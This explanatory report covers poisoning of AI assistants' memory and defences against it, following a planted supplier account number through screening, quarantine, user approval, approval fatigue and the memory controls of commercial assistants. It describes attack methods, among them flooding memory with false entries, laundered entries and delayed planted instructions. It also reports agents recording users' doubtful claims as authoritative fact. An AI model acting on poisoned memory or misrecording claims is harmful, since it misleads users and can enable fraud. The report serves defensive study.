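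The method also assumes that most of the retrieved memories are sound. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods memory with consistent false entries until they form the majority, so the true entry becomes the outlier. A real change could cause the same problem without an attack. If purchasing switches suppliers, the first entry to record the switch disagrees with all the old ones.

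### Screening a knowledge base

A company's knowledge base usually has several documents on a topic, so software can compare an entry with more material than one person's saved preferences would provide. A bad entry can also affect everyone who uses the knowledge base. The same screens can run either when someone adds a document or when the assistant retrieves it.

*SMSR* (2026) tested two retrieval-time defences on the policies of an invented company, with 450 trials for each. The first, also called SMSR, answers from random subsets of the stored entries, which limits the influence of any one entry. The second was a simplified version of A-MemGuard's check, in which the model answered once with the retrieved policies and once from its general knowledge. If the answers differed, the system used the general-knowledge answer.

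Attacks succeeded in 8.0% of trials with SMSR (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 10.9%) and in 3.8% with the simplified check (2.4% to 6.0%). The simplified check did well because the model had no information about the invented company, so a false policy always conflicted with its general knowledge. A correct policy would often conflict with it too, so the check could discard an answer that an employee needs from the knowledge base, such as which supplier the company has approved. Unlike the simplified check, SMSR provides a mathematical upper limit on the attack success rate under stated assumptions.

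Information about how entries arrived can help identify harmful ones when their content does not. Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* proposes a three-tier screen at retrieval. The first detector examines metadata, where the paper argues coordinated attacks leave traces. Twenty new documents from one account that all name the same supplier might look suspicious even if each is plausible, but a single edited line in a shared travel document would leave much less of a trace.

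### Changing a judge's threshold

If a judge gives each entry a risk score, the operator can make it stricter or more lenient by changing the threshold. Louck tested the full range of thresholds on three models, using a judge that scored each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness. The tests included 81 attacks that used laundered entries and 27 legitimate actions. The judge ran when the assistant was about to act on entries already in memory, so the results do not directly measure screening before storage.

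| Blocking threshold | Attacks that succeeded, out of 81 | Legitimate actions allowed, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| 5 | 3 (3.7%) | 9 (33.3%) |
| 20 | 15 (18.5%) | 23 (85.2%) |
| 50 | 18 (22.2%) | 24 (88.9%) |
| 75 | 21 (25.9%) | 27 (100%) |
| 100 | 45 (55.6%) | 27 (100%) |

A threshold of 0 blocks everything. Raising it from 20 to 75 allows the remaining four legitimate actions but also lets six more attacks through. Because there are only 27 legitimate cases, the true rate of allowing legitimate actions could still be about 87%, even when all 27 are allowed.

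No setting was both safe and useful, because many laundered entries received scores similar to those of legitimate ones. A judge that ran before storage might do better if it could read the original document, where a command to remember the supplier would still be visible. Reading the document would not help if it contained only a plain statement instead of a command.

### What to do with a flagged entry

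The software can drop a flagged entry, quarantine it, store it as inactive or ask the user. The choice matters because many flags are wrong. In the base-rate example, dropping every flagged entry would remove about 5 hostile memories and 100 useful ones. Dropping an entry is reasonable if the assistant chose to save it and can easily learn it again, such as a hotel preference. As with the write block, the assistant should tell the user when it drops something they asked it to save.

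Quarantine stores a flagged entry separately, where the assistant cannot retrieve it, so that someone can examine it and restore it if the flag was wrong. According to Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense*, a vendor's comparison page, OWASP's open-source Agent Memory Guard can quarantine an entry, allow it, block it or remove part of it. Hindsight, the other product compared, dropped quarantine. A company with a security team can review 105 entries, but most individual users will not, so their quarantined entries are effectively deleted.

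The software must also keep quarantined text from influencing the assistant indirectly. *MemForm* tested an adapted version of A-MemGuard that turns quarantined records into negative lessons and gives the assistant the relevant ones when it makes later decisions. If the software mistakenly flags the coordinator's approved supplier, such a lesson could steer the assistant away from the correct choice.

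An inactive entry stays in the main store, but the assistant does not use it unless better evidence arrives. The supplier line could become active once the purchasing register confirms it. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, is a system for making agents more reliable. It gives less weight to risky memories and archives outdated or conflicting ones. Its tests covered mistakes in ordinary work rather than attacks.

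Asking the user makes most sense when the user knows the answer and a mistake would have serious consequences. The employee can confirm a need for step-free access immediately, but may have to call purchasing about a supplier's bank account. Software can use different options for different levels of risk. Aegis rejects entries that its language model rates as hostile with at least 80% confidence, and stores less certain cases with a flag. For bank details, holding the entry until someone has checked it would be safer than storing it with a flag that the assistant may ignore.

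## Can users catch a bad memory by approving or reviewing it?

Users can catch some bad memories, but they are likely to approve many, especially if the assistant asks often or does not show where an entry came from. The employee can easily reject a false hotel preference. To reject the supplier line, they would have to check with purchasing or know that an outside account had edited the travel document.

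An assistant can involve the user at four points.

| Design | What the user sees | When | Would the supplier line look suspicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice after saving | A message that memory has changed, sometimes with the new text | Just after the save, while the user is reading the summary | A little, because the employee asked only for a summary |
| Approval before saving | The proposed entry, with buttons to save or reject it | In the middle of the task | Only if the prompt names the document and its last editor |
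| Periodic review | A list of all saved entries | Weeks or months later | Hardly, because it reads like something the employee once said |
| Approval before a consequential action | The payment and the entry behind it | When the employee settles the invoices | Probably, if the prompt shows the account number and its source |

A notice interrupts the user least, but the entry stays in use until someone deletes it. Gemini showed such a notice when it saved the false details in Rehberger's demonstration. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial assistants, recommends that notices state the category of information, the purpose, the expected retention period and the risks. The supplier line could look acceptable on all four, so a notice also needs to name the source.

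If users must approve an entry before it is saved, the entries they reject never enter memory. This is hard to arrange when a separate memory manager writes after the conversation, because the user may have left. Microsoft notes that memory events usually happen separately from the user's interactions, which disrupts the usual ways of involving a person. The software could hold the entry until the next session, but by then the employee may have forgotten the travel document.

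A list is useful for correcting old preferences, but it may be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* warns that assistants can store more about users than users can see. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) interviewed people about whether they noticed memory updates and what they did about them. *What should AI forget?* (2026) had participants try different controls on the same task and rate the mental effort, the clarity of the memory and their trust in it. Such ratings can help a designer choose a clear interface, but to measure whether users catch bad memories, researchers would have to plant a false entry and count how many people remove it.

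If the assistant asks the user to confirm a memory just before acting on it, it can take into account what is at stake. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that whether a memory needs checking also depends on how it will be used. A stored address may be good enough for posting routine printed documents but not for shipping an expensive item. The assistant could likewise list the supplier among several options without asking, but should ask before paying it. Until then, however, the false entry stays in memory and can slant the assistant's advice.

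### Approval fatigue

People who have to click "approve" repeatedly tend to stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding assistant approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the 97% does not prove that users were careless. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they have found a danger.

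A controlled study of 1,053 paid testers gives clearer evidence. A research vendor hired them to work on code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

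More than four in five testers missed the command even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the study makes it hard to treat a click as evidence that someone has read the prompt.

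Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Some reports fell into both groups. Incident reports leave out cases where a prompt prevented harm, so these numbers are not failure rates.

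An assistant also should not treat repeated approvals as permission to ask less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on three kinds of prompt. Few people read or understood the permission screens Android showed when they installed an app. In a 2010 field experiment, people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked familiar. A large 2013 field study found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended heavily on their design.

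Habituation and design probably affect how people respond to memory prompts, as they do with browser warnings, but the rates at which people ignored browser warnings do not carry over. A browser warning appears when the user is about to open a page already flagged as dangerous. A memory prompt usually shows a sentence that looks harmless, its effects may come weeks later, and the evidence against it may be in another document. A bad memory could therefore be harder to recognise than a bad website.

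### When a careful user approves the wrong thing

A user can read every word of a prompt and still approve something harmful, because the stored text may not match what the prompt displayed. A prompt might offer to save "travel preferences" while the entry contains a supplier's account number. A summary can also state a claim more confidently than the user did, as stored notes sometimes did in PASB, a test described by Lin and colleagues. If an employee says "I think we use this firm," the entry might call it the approved supplier. The prompt should therefore display the final text, and the software should save it unchanged.

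The same mismatch can occur with actions. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering", where the action that runs differs from the one the user approved.

The prompt has to show where the text came from as well as the text itself. Otherwise, the prompts for the travel coordinator's line and the fraudster's could be identical.

A user may also say "yes" to one question and have it counted as the answer to another. In the Gemini case, the assistant treated a reply to a harmless question as permission to save. A button outside the chat, tied to a single entry, would avoid this confusion. It should be equally clear what a refusal covers. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

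### Approval for one exact value and tool

*PerMIT* addresses several of these problems by asking the user to approve an exact value for a specific tool. For the travel document, this would work as follows.

1. The assistant opens the document, and the software stores its text as untrusted.
2. Weeks later, the employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier. A second model, which can read untrusted memory but has no tools, finds the account number, and the planning model receives only a reference to it.
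3. The planning model puts the reference into the payment call. The software pauses the call and shows the employee the exact account number, the fact that it came from a tool's output, the employee's request and a description of the source, which it marks as unverified.
4. If the employee refuses, the payment does not run. If they accept, the software makes a trusted copy of the number for use with the payment tool, and sends exactly the number that it displayed.

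An attacker therefore cannot swap the account number after the employee approves it. The approval does not cover any other tool, so using the number in an email would require a new approval prompt.

The proof behind PerMIT assumes the employee decides correctly. It guarantees that untrusted text cannot bypass the approval prompt, but not that the employee knows whose account it is. Software made all the decisions in the tests, so the tests don't measure how people respond.

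The tests also don't show how much work the prompts would create. With language models making the decisions, the gate received 98 to 125 requests over 120 harmless checks, or about one per check. The researchers chose those checks to exercise memory, so everyday use could produce fewer requests. PerMIT limits the number by asking each user only once about a given value and tool, as long as it keeps the trusted copy.

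It can also share approvals between users. In the main experiments, once ten users had confirmed an entry for a tool, it could skip the prompt for everyone else unless someone had disputed the entry. In a simulation of 120 users, sharing reduced required approvals by an average of 2.36 per user, or 38%. The risk of accepting a poisoned entry was higher in the simulations when reviewers made the same mistakes. Ten employees could easily make the same mistake if they all saw the same convincing supplier line and none of them called purchasing.

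### Checking memory once and freezing it

Another approach is to have experts check the whole memory before anyone relies on it. In *VerificAgent*, Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025) tried this with agents that operate office software. An agent first practised on 50 tasks and wrote down what it had learned. Experts then corrected or deleted entries, and the software froze the memory so the agent could use it but not change it.

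To test the protection, the researchers gave the agent 60 hostile instructions, one at a time. Automatic filters stopped 47, and human reviewers removed the other 13. Catching all 13 is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 75%, because the sample is so small. The hostile entries were also fairly conspicuous. One was an instruction never to ask before deleting old versions of files, which looks much more alarming than the name of a travel firm.

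The scoring may also make the filters look better than they were. An instruction counted as stored only if it survived word for word or with tiny changes, so an entry that kept the hostile meaning in different words would have counted as a success for the defence.

Experienced annotators reviewed 50 entries in about 7 minutes when software highlighted doubtful phrases, compared with 60 minutes using a spreadsheet. But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed assistant may produce thousands of memory events a day. At about 8.4 seconds each, reviewing 2,000 events would take more than four and a half hours.

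Most of the improvement in task completion came from having a memory at all. One agent completed 25% of 36 PowerPoint tasks without memory, 47.2% with unchecked memory and about 52% after the experts had corrected it. The corrections added two completed tasks.

Freezing memory between reviews works for a company's booking procedures, because they rarely change and the purchasing department can check them for everyone. But a personal assistant needs to save new requests, such as the employee's request for step-free access, without waiting for the next review.

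### How many prompts a week

If an assistant had to ask before saving anything the user had not explicitly told it to remember, it would have to ask about almost every save. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates in ChatGPT and classified 95.36% as automatic, which would have meant about 6,700 requests for confirmation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 96% of ChatGPT memory entries were saved without a direct command from the user, though it looked for explicit phrases and may have missed requests worded differently.

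The earlier 10,000-write screening example can show how the timing of prompts affects their number. Suppose a company has 200 employees, and each employee's assistant makes 50 memory writes a week. Of these 10,000 writes, 1,000 come from tainted sessions, including all 5 hostile writes. Suppose also that each assistant takes one consequential action a week that relies on an untrusted entry, and that 2 of these 200 actions rely on hostile entries.

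A careless approval means that the employee clicks without reading. If everyone who reads the prompt makes the right decision, then

hostile approvals = hostile requests × share of careless approvals.

The last two columns set the careless share at 50% and 86.4%. The second figure is a pessimistic case, based on the share of testers in Anthropic's study who missed the dangerous command.

| When the assistant asks | Prompts per employee | Hostile requests in the company | Hostile approvals at 50% | Hostile approvals at 86.4% |
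|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every write | 50 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Writes from tainted sessions | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Risky uses | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Asking users to confirm writes only from tainted sessions removes 90% of the prompts and, if the taint labels are correct, still shows them every hostile write. But users will approve fewer hostile writes only if they also become more careful. Testers missed 95% of hostile writes late in their sessions and 83% early on. If employees missed 95% when they faced 50 prompts and 83% when they faced five, the number of hostile writes approved would fall only from about 4.8 to 4.2.

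Asking only about risky uses leaves all five hostile entries in memory, where they can still affect advice. It also makes hostile requests more common among the prompts. An employee would see one in 100 prompts, compared with one in 200 if the assistant asked only about writes in tainted sessions and one in 2,000 if it asked about every write.

### Fewer prompts that show the source

The usual reply to the fatigue objection is that an assistant should ask less often, ask at the moment of decision, and show where the information came from. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of showing the source on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

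In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a hostile note from a vendor leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into the report. When the agent asks to send the report, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. The harmful step, copying the data, came earlier. A payment based on the supplier entry would also follow from an earlier harmful step.

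| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

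Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the consequence may also have helped, but this is less certain. After adjustment, the result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the full log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt. A memory entry that the assistant has rewritten several times could cause the same difficulty.

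If these rates applied to the two hostile payments in the company example, employees would approve about 1.1 a week with the short description and 0.5 with the most informative prompt. That prompt takes 33 seconds to answer, so one a week is a small burden, but 50 would take nearly half an hour. Employees would probably do worse in practice, because people who expect half of all requests to be unsafe have more reason to pay attention than people who see one unsafe request in a hundred.

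*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that showing people fewer prompts did not make them more careful. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group had to allow or deny every action. A second group was shown 10 actions selected by a model, including all 7 that went beyond the task. A third group set standing rules to allow, ask about or never permit four kinds of action, and saw 10.9 prompts on average.

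The group that decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. The group whose prompts the model selected blocked 53.9%, even though those prompts were fewer and more relevant. The group with standing rules blocked 39.6%, or 20.1 percentage points less than the first group after adjustment. Participants in the standing-rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw.

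The excessive actions in Yan's study included buying travel insurance and an airport lounge pass, which a user might want, so approving one was not always a mistake. A session of 18 actions is also too short to show whether fewer prompts would prevent fatigue over several months. But the results do suggest that fewer prompts are not enough without better information.

Neither experiment asked people to approve memory entries. VerificAgent's reviewers did check memory, but they were experts reading a whole file, not users interrupted during a task. The evidence for using fewer, better-timed memory prompts that show the source therefore comes from studies of other kinds of approval.

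On that evidence, a product should use approval for the few consequential actions that other checks cannot settle. If TMA-NM's two trusted sources confirm the supplier's account, the employee does not need a prompt. Otherwise, before the payment goes through, the employee should see the supplier's full account number, the name of the travel document and the user account that last edited it.

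## What can be controlled when memory is drawn from past chats?

With chat-history memory, users can limit which conversations the assistant draws on and correct much of what it remembers, but they can rarely approve a fact before the assistant uses it. Suppose the employee asked for a summary of the travel document and never told the assistant to remember anything. The conversation still contains the document's text, a summary that names the approved supplier, and the employee's own request for step-free access. The assistant can draw on any of these in a later session.

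### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use past chats

The simplest design keeps old conversations and searches them when a question comes up. Claude can do this on paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the search appears as a tool call, and Claude cites the chats it refers to. If the employee asks which supplier the company books through, the search could return the old summary, even though nobody saved the supplier as a fact.

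Another design builds a profile in the background. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes a process that combines information from many ChatGPT conversations and keeps revising the profile. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The user can read a summary of the profile. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories. In the employee's case, the process might merge the travel chat with others into a statement that the company uses this supplier.

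The third design extracts facts during the conversation. Claude switched to this design in August 2026, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains. Claude now saves topics as the user chats instead of summarising conversations afterwards, and the user can read, edit or delete each topic as a short file. Anthropic still offers an older version on Enterprise plans, which rebuilds a summary every 24 hours. Topics resemble saved memory because the supplier would appear in a file the employee can open, but Claude can save the supplier without being asked.

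Google is less specific about how Gemini's memory works. It says that Gemini remembers key details and preferences from past chats, which could mean that Gemini searches those chats or keeps a profile of the user. Google announced in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* (2025) that this setting would be on by default. Users can also ask Gemini to look at past chats before it responds, according to *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

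Outside accounts fill some of the gaps with inference. In chiemi_baba's forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, another user concluded from OpenAI's help page that ChatGPT's memory is not a complete searchable archive. Pulipaka and colleagues tested setups modelled on commercial assistants, but they classified ChatGPT as a saved-memory product, which no longer fits its newer memory. In a pilot for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a model updated a user profile over eight rounds and was told to keep every earlier entry unless a new message directly contradicted it. The paper presents this as a copy of how deployed systems favour keeping information, but acknowledges that the instruction itself makes the profile likely to grow.

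### Less effort for the user, less control over each fact

The case for chat-history memory is that people don't want to manage a list. Saved memories in ChatGPT depended on strong cues such as "remember", and OpenAI compares the experience to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. OpenAI also acknowledged, in a statement quoted by the technology news site Thurrott, that entries went out of date and contradicted one another. With a background profile, the employee's need for step-free access can carry over to the next trip without a special request. A supplier the company dropped last year may also disappear from memory without anyone deleting it.

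In OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% with its 2025 system to 82.8% with its 2026 system, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1% (Windows Report, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*). These tests measure ordinary usefulness, not resistance to false information.

The objection to this convenience is that it removes the points where other controls operate. A background process may revise many statements at once, hours after the employee has left, so there is no single write to approve. A confirmation prompt the next morning would have to show the employee the rewritten profile and which conversations led to the changes.

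Source labels become less informative as a profile draws on more conversations. Suppose each chat has a probability p of containing untrusted content, independently of the others. The probability that a profile built from n chats includes at least one such chat is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5% and n at 50, this is about 92%. A single label for the whole profile would therefore nearly always be "untrusted", and a gate relying on it would block almost everything. The software would need a separate label for each statement, which brings back the problem of tracing a rewritten sentence to its sources.

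There may also be no fixed entry to delete. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records every source visible to the model when it writes a memory. Deleting a source makes everything derived from it unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had processed four turns at a time. Scores for answering questions from what remained fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn processing. Vendors could therefore make chat-history memory easier to repair by summarising smaller pieces.

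Search avoids some of these problems because the original chat survives as a separate item. However, *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of search-based stores cannot inspect what the software has indexed. The employee can read the old chat but cannot tell which passage the software will retrieve for a future question.

A company can reasonably let an assistant rely on a background profile for writing style or hotel preferences, but it should not let the assistant take a supplier's account number from that profile.

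### Drift without an attacker

Memory can become less accurate even when nobody tries to poison it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this with PASB, a benchmark of 1,600 tasks. In each task, the user makes a doubtful claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wipe the conversation but keep any notes the agent wrote, and ask three neutral questions in a new session. In one case, a user insisted that throwing belongings away was never right. The agent saved this as a preference and later told the user's client to catalogue every item in a cluttered room.

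Across 16 models on Hermes and OpenClaw, the agent's notes presented the claim as more authoritative than the user had in 38.8% of runs, for instance by recording an opinion as a background fact. In 25.0% of runs, the notes left out that the claim came from the user. Averaged over four measures, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it had not.

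That gap overstates the effect of saving if models that tend to save a claim also tend to agree with it. When Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the gap was still 28.4 percentage points. The newest models relied on claims less often, but saving still made a large difference, with rates of 40.8% when the claim was saved and 16.8% when it was not.

Changing the notes gives better evidence of cause. The researchers tried three corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3, each made over two turns before the new session. The table shows the percentage of later answers on the same subject that relied on the claim.

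| Correction | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| Agent receives an instruction to treat every note as unverified | 27.8 | 29.4 |

The reductions are small partly because this model saved the claim in less than a quarter of runs, so most runs had no note to fix. Across all tasks, two turns of editing reduced reliance to about the level of runs with no saved claim. But about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards, perhaps with a correction beside them. An employee who asks an assistant to forget the supplier should therefore check that the text is gone.

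A strong instruction against saving, given before the first chat, worked about as well as editing afterwards. Mao and colleagues did not test how much any of these measures reduced useful personalisation. They tested notes in agent software rather than the background profiles in consumer assistants, although those profiles involve the same kind of rewriting.

An answer based on memory can also change what the user says next. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from US census survey data. Each user had 80 sessions with an assistant. After session s, the software added a summary σ of the transcript τₛ to the existing record:

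mₛ = mₛ₋₁ ⊕ σ(τₛ).

Only one of the two versions of the assistant could read this record while answering. Both kept a record, so any difference between the records came from the effect of memory on the conversations.

Users stated a personal detail in about 21% of opening messages, both with and without memory. In later messages, after the assistant had replied, the share was 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without. With memory, 38.1% of the assistant's replies carried forward a detail from an earlier session, often by taking it for granted. Users confirmed the detail or did not object, and the next summary recorded it again.

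To test whether this process reinforced itself, Kaneko and colleagues removed all mentions of some attributes from the assistant's replies over ten sessions. Later disclosure of those attributes fell 2.3 times as much as the effect of individual replies would predict. A mention therefore both prompted the next message and made further mentions more likely.

The study is mainly about privacy, and most of the details the assistant carried forward were correct. But the users, played by Claude Sonnet 5 in the main experiment, often left wrong details uncorrected, and these also went back into the record. A pilot with eight people pointed in the same direction but was too small to estimate how common the effect is.

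The supplier could become established in the same way. The assistant might ask whether to check rates with "your usual supplier", and the employee might reply, "Yes, for two nights." The history would then contain a message in which the employee appears to confirm that the firm is their usual supplier.

### What would help after the travel document was summarised?

Building memory only from the user's messages would initially keep out both the document and the assistant's summary of it. In the Trojan Hippo tests, this stopped most attacks, but the assistant could seldom recall its own suggestions. The software would have to withhold everything else from the model that writes the memory, because instructions alone may not be enough. Kaneko and colleagues told their summarising model to record only what the user had said, and it still recorded details that the assistant had introduced. But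 without the assistant's messages, a reply such as "Yes, for two nights" makes little sense, because the question is missing.

Excluding tainted conversations is a stronger protection. If the software stores the taint flag with the transcript, both the search and the background process can skip the travel chat. Like the write block, this also loses the employee's request for step-free access. Users can make a similar exclusion themselves with a temporary chat, but only if they think to start one before opening the document.

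Showing which past chats shaped an answer would help the employee notice the problem later. ChatGPT can list sources below a response, such as an old chat, a file or an email. If the list includes the chat about the travel document, the employee can open it and see that the supplier's name came from there. They would still have to check the document's editing history to find out who wrote that line. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor behind a response, and Google warns that Gemini's label for saved information is occasionally wrong, so a missing source or label is weak evidence that memory wasn't used.

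Editing works best when the user can see everything the assistant has stored. In Claude, the employee can delete the sentence about the supplier from a topic. The employee can also correct ChatGPT's summary, but OpenAI says it may omit details, so the supplier could affect answers without appearing in the summary. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references but leaves the source in place, so the employee would also need to delete the travel chat. In Claude, deleting a chat does not remove topics already saved from it.

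Some limits apply to certain types of information, whatever their source. Anthropic says Claude never saves financial account numbers to memory, even if the user asks. This rule would keep the fraudster's account number out of the topics, but not the supplier's name. A search of past chats might still find the number in the original conversation.

The assistant can also avoid treating remembered details as settled. Kaneko and colleagues instructed it not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm a personal attribute unless the user raised it. In tests on two models, this reduced what the record revealed to about the level without memory. Helpfulness did not change, and the assistant kept most of its improvement in consistency with earlier conversations. Removing personal details from the user's messages or the stored summaries lost much more of that improvement. Under a similar rule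 for suppliers, the assistant would ask the employee which firm to use without suggesting one.

Switching memory off stops the supplier from influencing new answers, but the effect may not last. OpenAI says turning Memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may draw on them again if the user turns Memory back on. Claude has separate switches for memory and for searching past chats, so the employee would have to turn off both. Google lets some Gemini users turn off personalisation for a single chat, but other chats can still draw on that one.

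Gemini also lets users regenerate a response without personalisation. The employee could use this to compare two lists of travel firms. If the supplier comes first only in the personalised list, memory may be the reason, though the order can also change by chance between attempts.

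## How far do separate, expiring and temporary memories limit harm?

Limiting where a memory can be used and how long it lasts can keep a bad entry out of most conversations, even if nobody recognises it as bad. The entry can still do harm wherever the assistant can read it, and some ordinary features let an entry outlast its expiry date or spread beyond its project.

Scope determines which projects, agents or tasks can read an entry, and expiry determines how long it lasts. A temporary mode or an off switch determines whether a session uses memory. The software applies these limits without judging the supplier line, so it treats the travel coordinator's version and the fraudster's the same way.

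### How many sessions a bad entry reaches

Suppose the employee has s sessions a day and the assistant retrieves the supplier entry in a share r of them. If the entry lasts d days, the expected number of sessions it reaches is

N = r × s × d.

With five sessions a day and retrieval in 10% of them, the entry reaches 14 sessions under a 28-day expiry and about 183 in a year without one. If the sessions are independent, the chance that the assistant retrieves the entry at least once is

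1 − (1 − r)^(s × d).

| Lifetime of the entry | Expected sessions reached | Chance of at least one retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 41% |
| 7 days | 3.5 | 97% |
| 28 days | 14 | Over 99.9% |
| 365 days | About 183 | Over 99.9% |

The 28-day expiry prevents 92% of a year's exposure, but the assistant will almost certainly retrieve the entry before it expires. Expiry is therefore more useful against slanted advice, which does a little harm each time, than against a fraudulent payment, which only has to succeed once. Delayed attacks can also succeed within 28 days. In the Trojan Hippo tests, planted instructions still worked after 100 harmless sessions, or 20 days at five sessions a day.

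Separation reduces N only if it keeps the entry out of sessions in which the assistant would have retrieved it. If one in five of the employee's sessions belongs to a travel project and retrievals are spread evenly across sessions, confining the entry to that project cuts the 14 sessions to about 3. But a supplier's name comes up mostly in travel planning, so most of the 14 may already be in that project.

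Separating the tools as well gives more protection. The assistant could read outside documents in a planning project and pay invoices in another, with no shared memory. It might still recommend the fraudster's firm, but the planted account number would not be in memory when it paid an invoice.

### Project memory in ChatGPT and Claude

A ChatGPT project groups related chats and files. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes two memory settings for projects, one of which is project-only memory. With this setting, chats in the project can draw on one another but not on the user's saved memories or any conversation outside the project, and outside chats cannot draw on the project.

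With default memory, project chats on Enterprise and Edu plans can use saved memories but cannot exchange context with conversations outside the project. On other plans, including Business, project chats can exchange context with outside conversations. An employee on a Business plan who summarises the travel document in such a project could therefore see the supplier mentioned again in an unrelated chat.

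ChatGPT has no global setting for project-only memory, so the employee has to choose it for each project. A change can take a few hours to apply. Switching to project-only memory also removes the project's information from memory used elsewhere. ChatGPT doesn't list what a project remembers, so the employee can't check the project's memory for the supplier. They can only delete the chat that information came from or, if the settings allow, move that chat out of the project.

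Shared projects always use project-only memory, which keeps each member's private memories from colleagues. But a member with edit access can add a file that the assistant uses in everyone's project chats. If ten colleagues each had one session a day in the project, and retrieval happened at the same 10% rate, the supplier would reach 28 sessions in 28 days.

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic described each Claude project's memory as separate from other projects and from chats outside projects. By November, Claude could also use a project's memory in chats outside projects, unless the user turned off "Use account memory" for that project. Other projects still cannot read that memory directly, but if Claude mentions the supplier in a general chat and saves it again there, the new entry could reach them through the user's general memory. Users who set up a project under the earlier rule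 should check the setting.

### Temporary chats and off switches

OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* all describe a mode that keeps a new conversation out of memory. The modes differ in whether the assistant can read existing memories. For Gemini, the evidence on this is an older Android Authority report, which cited Google's support page, that temporary chats did not offer personalised responses.

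| Mode | Reads existing memory? | Writes to memory? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat, Personalized | Yes | No | A copy for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, Unpersonalized | No | No | A copy for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT with Memory off | No | No | Past chats |
| Claude incognito chat | No, but profile preferences apply | No | A copy for 30 days, or longer under an organisation's policy |
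| Claude chat with memory off | No | No | The chat, which later chats can search |
| Claude with memory paused | No | No | All existing entries |
| Gemini temporary chat | No | No | A copy for 72 hours |
| Gemini with Memory off | Not past chats | Not from chats | Saved chats and the user's saved instructions |

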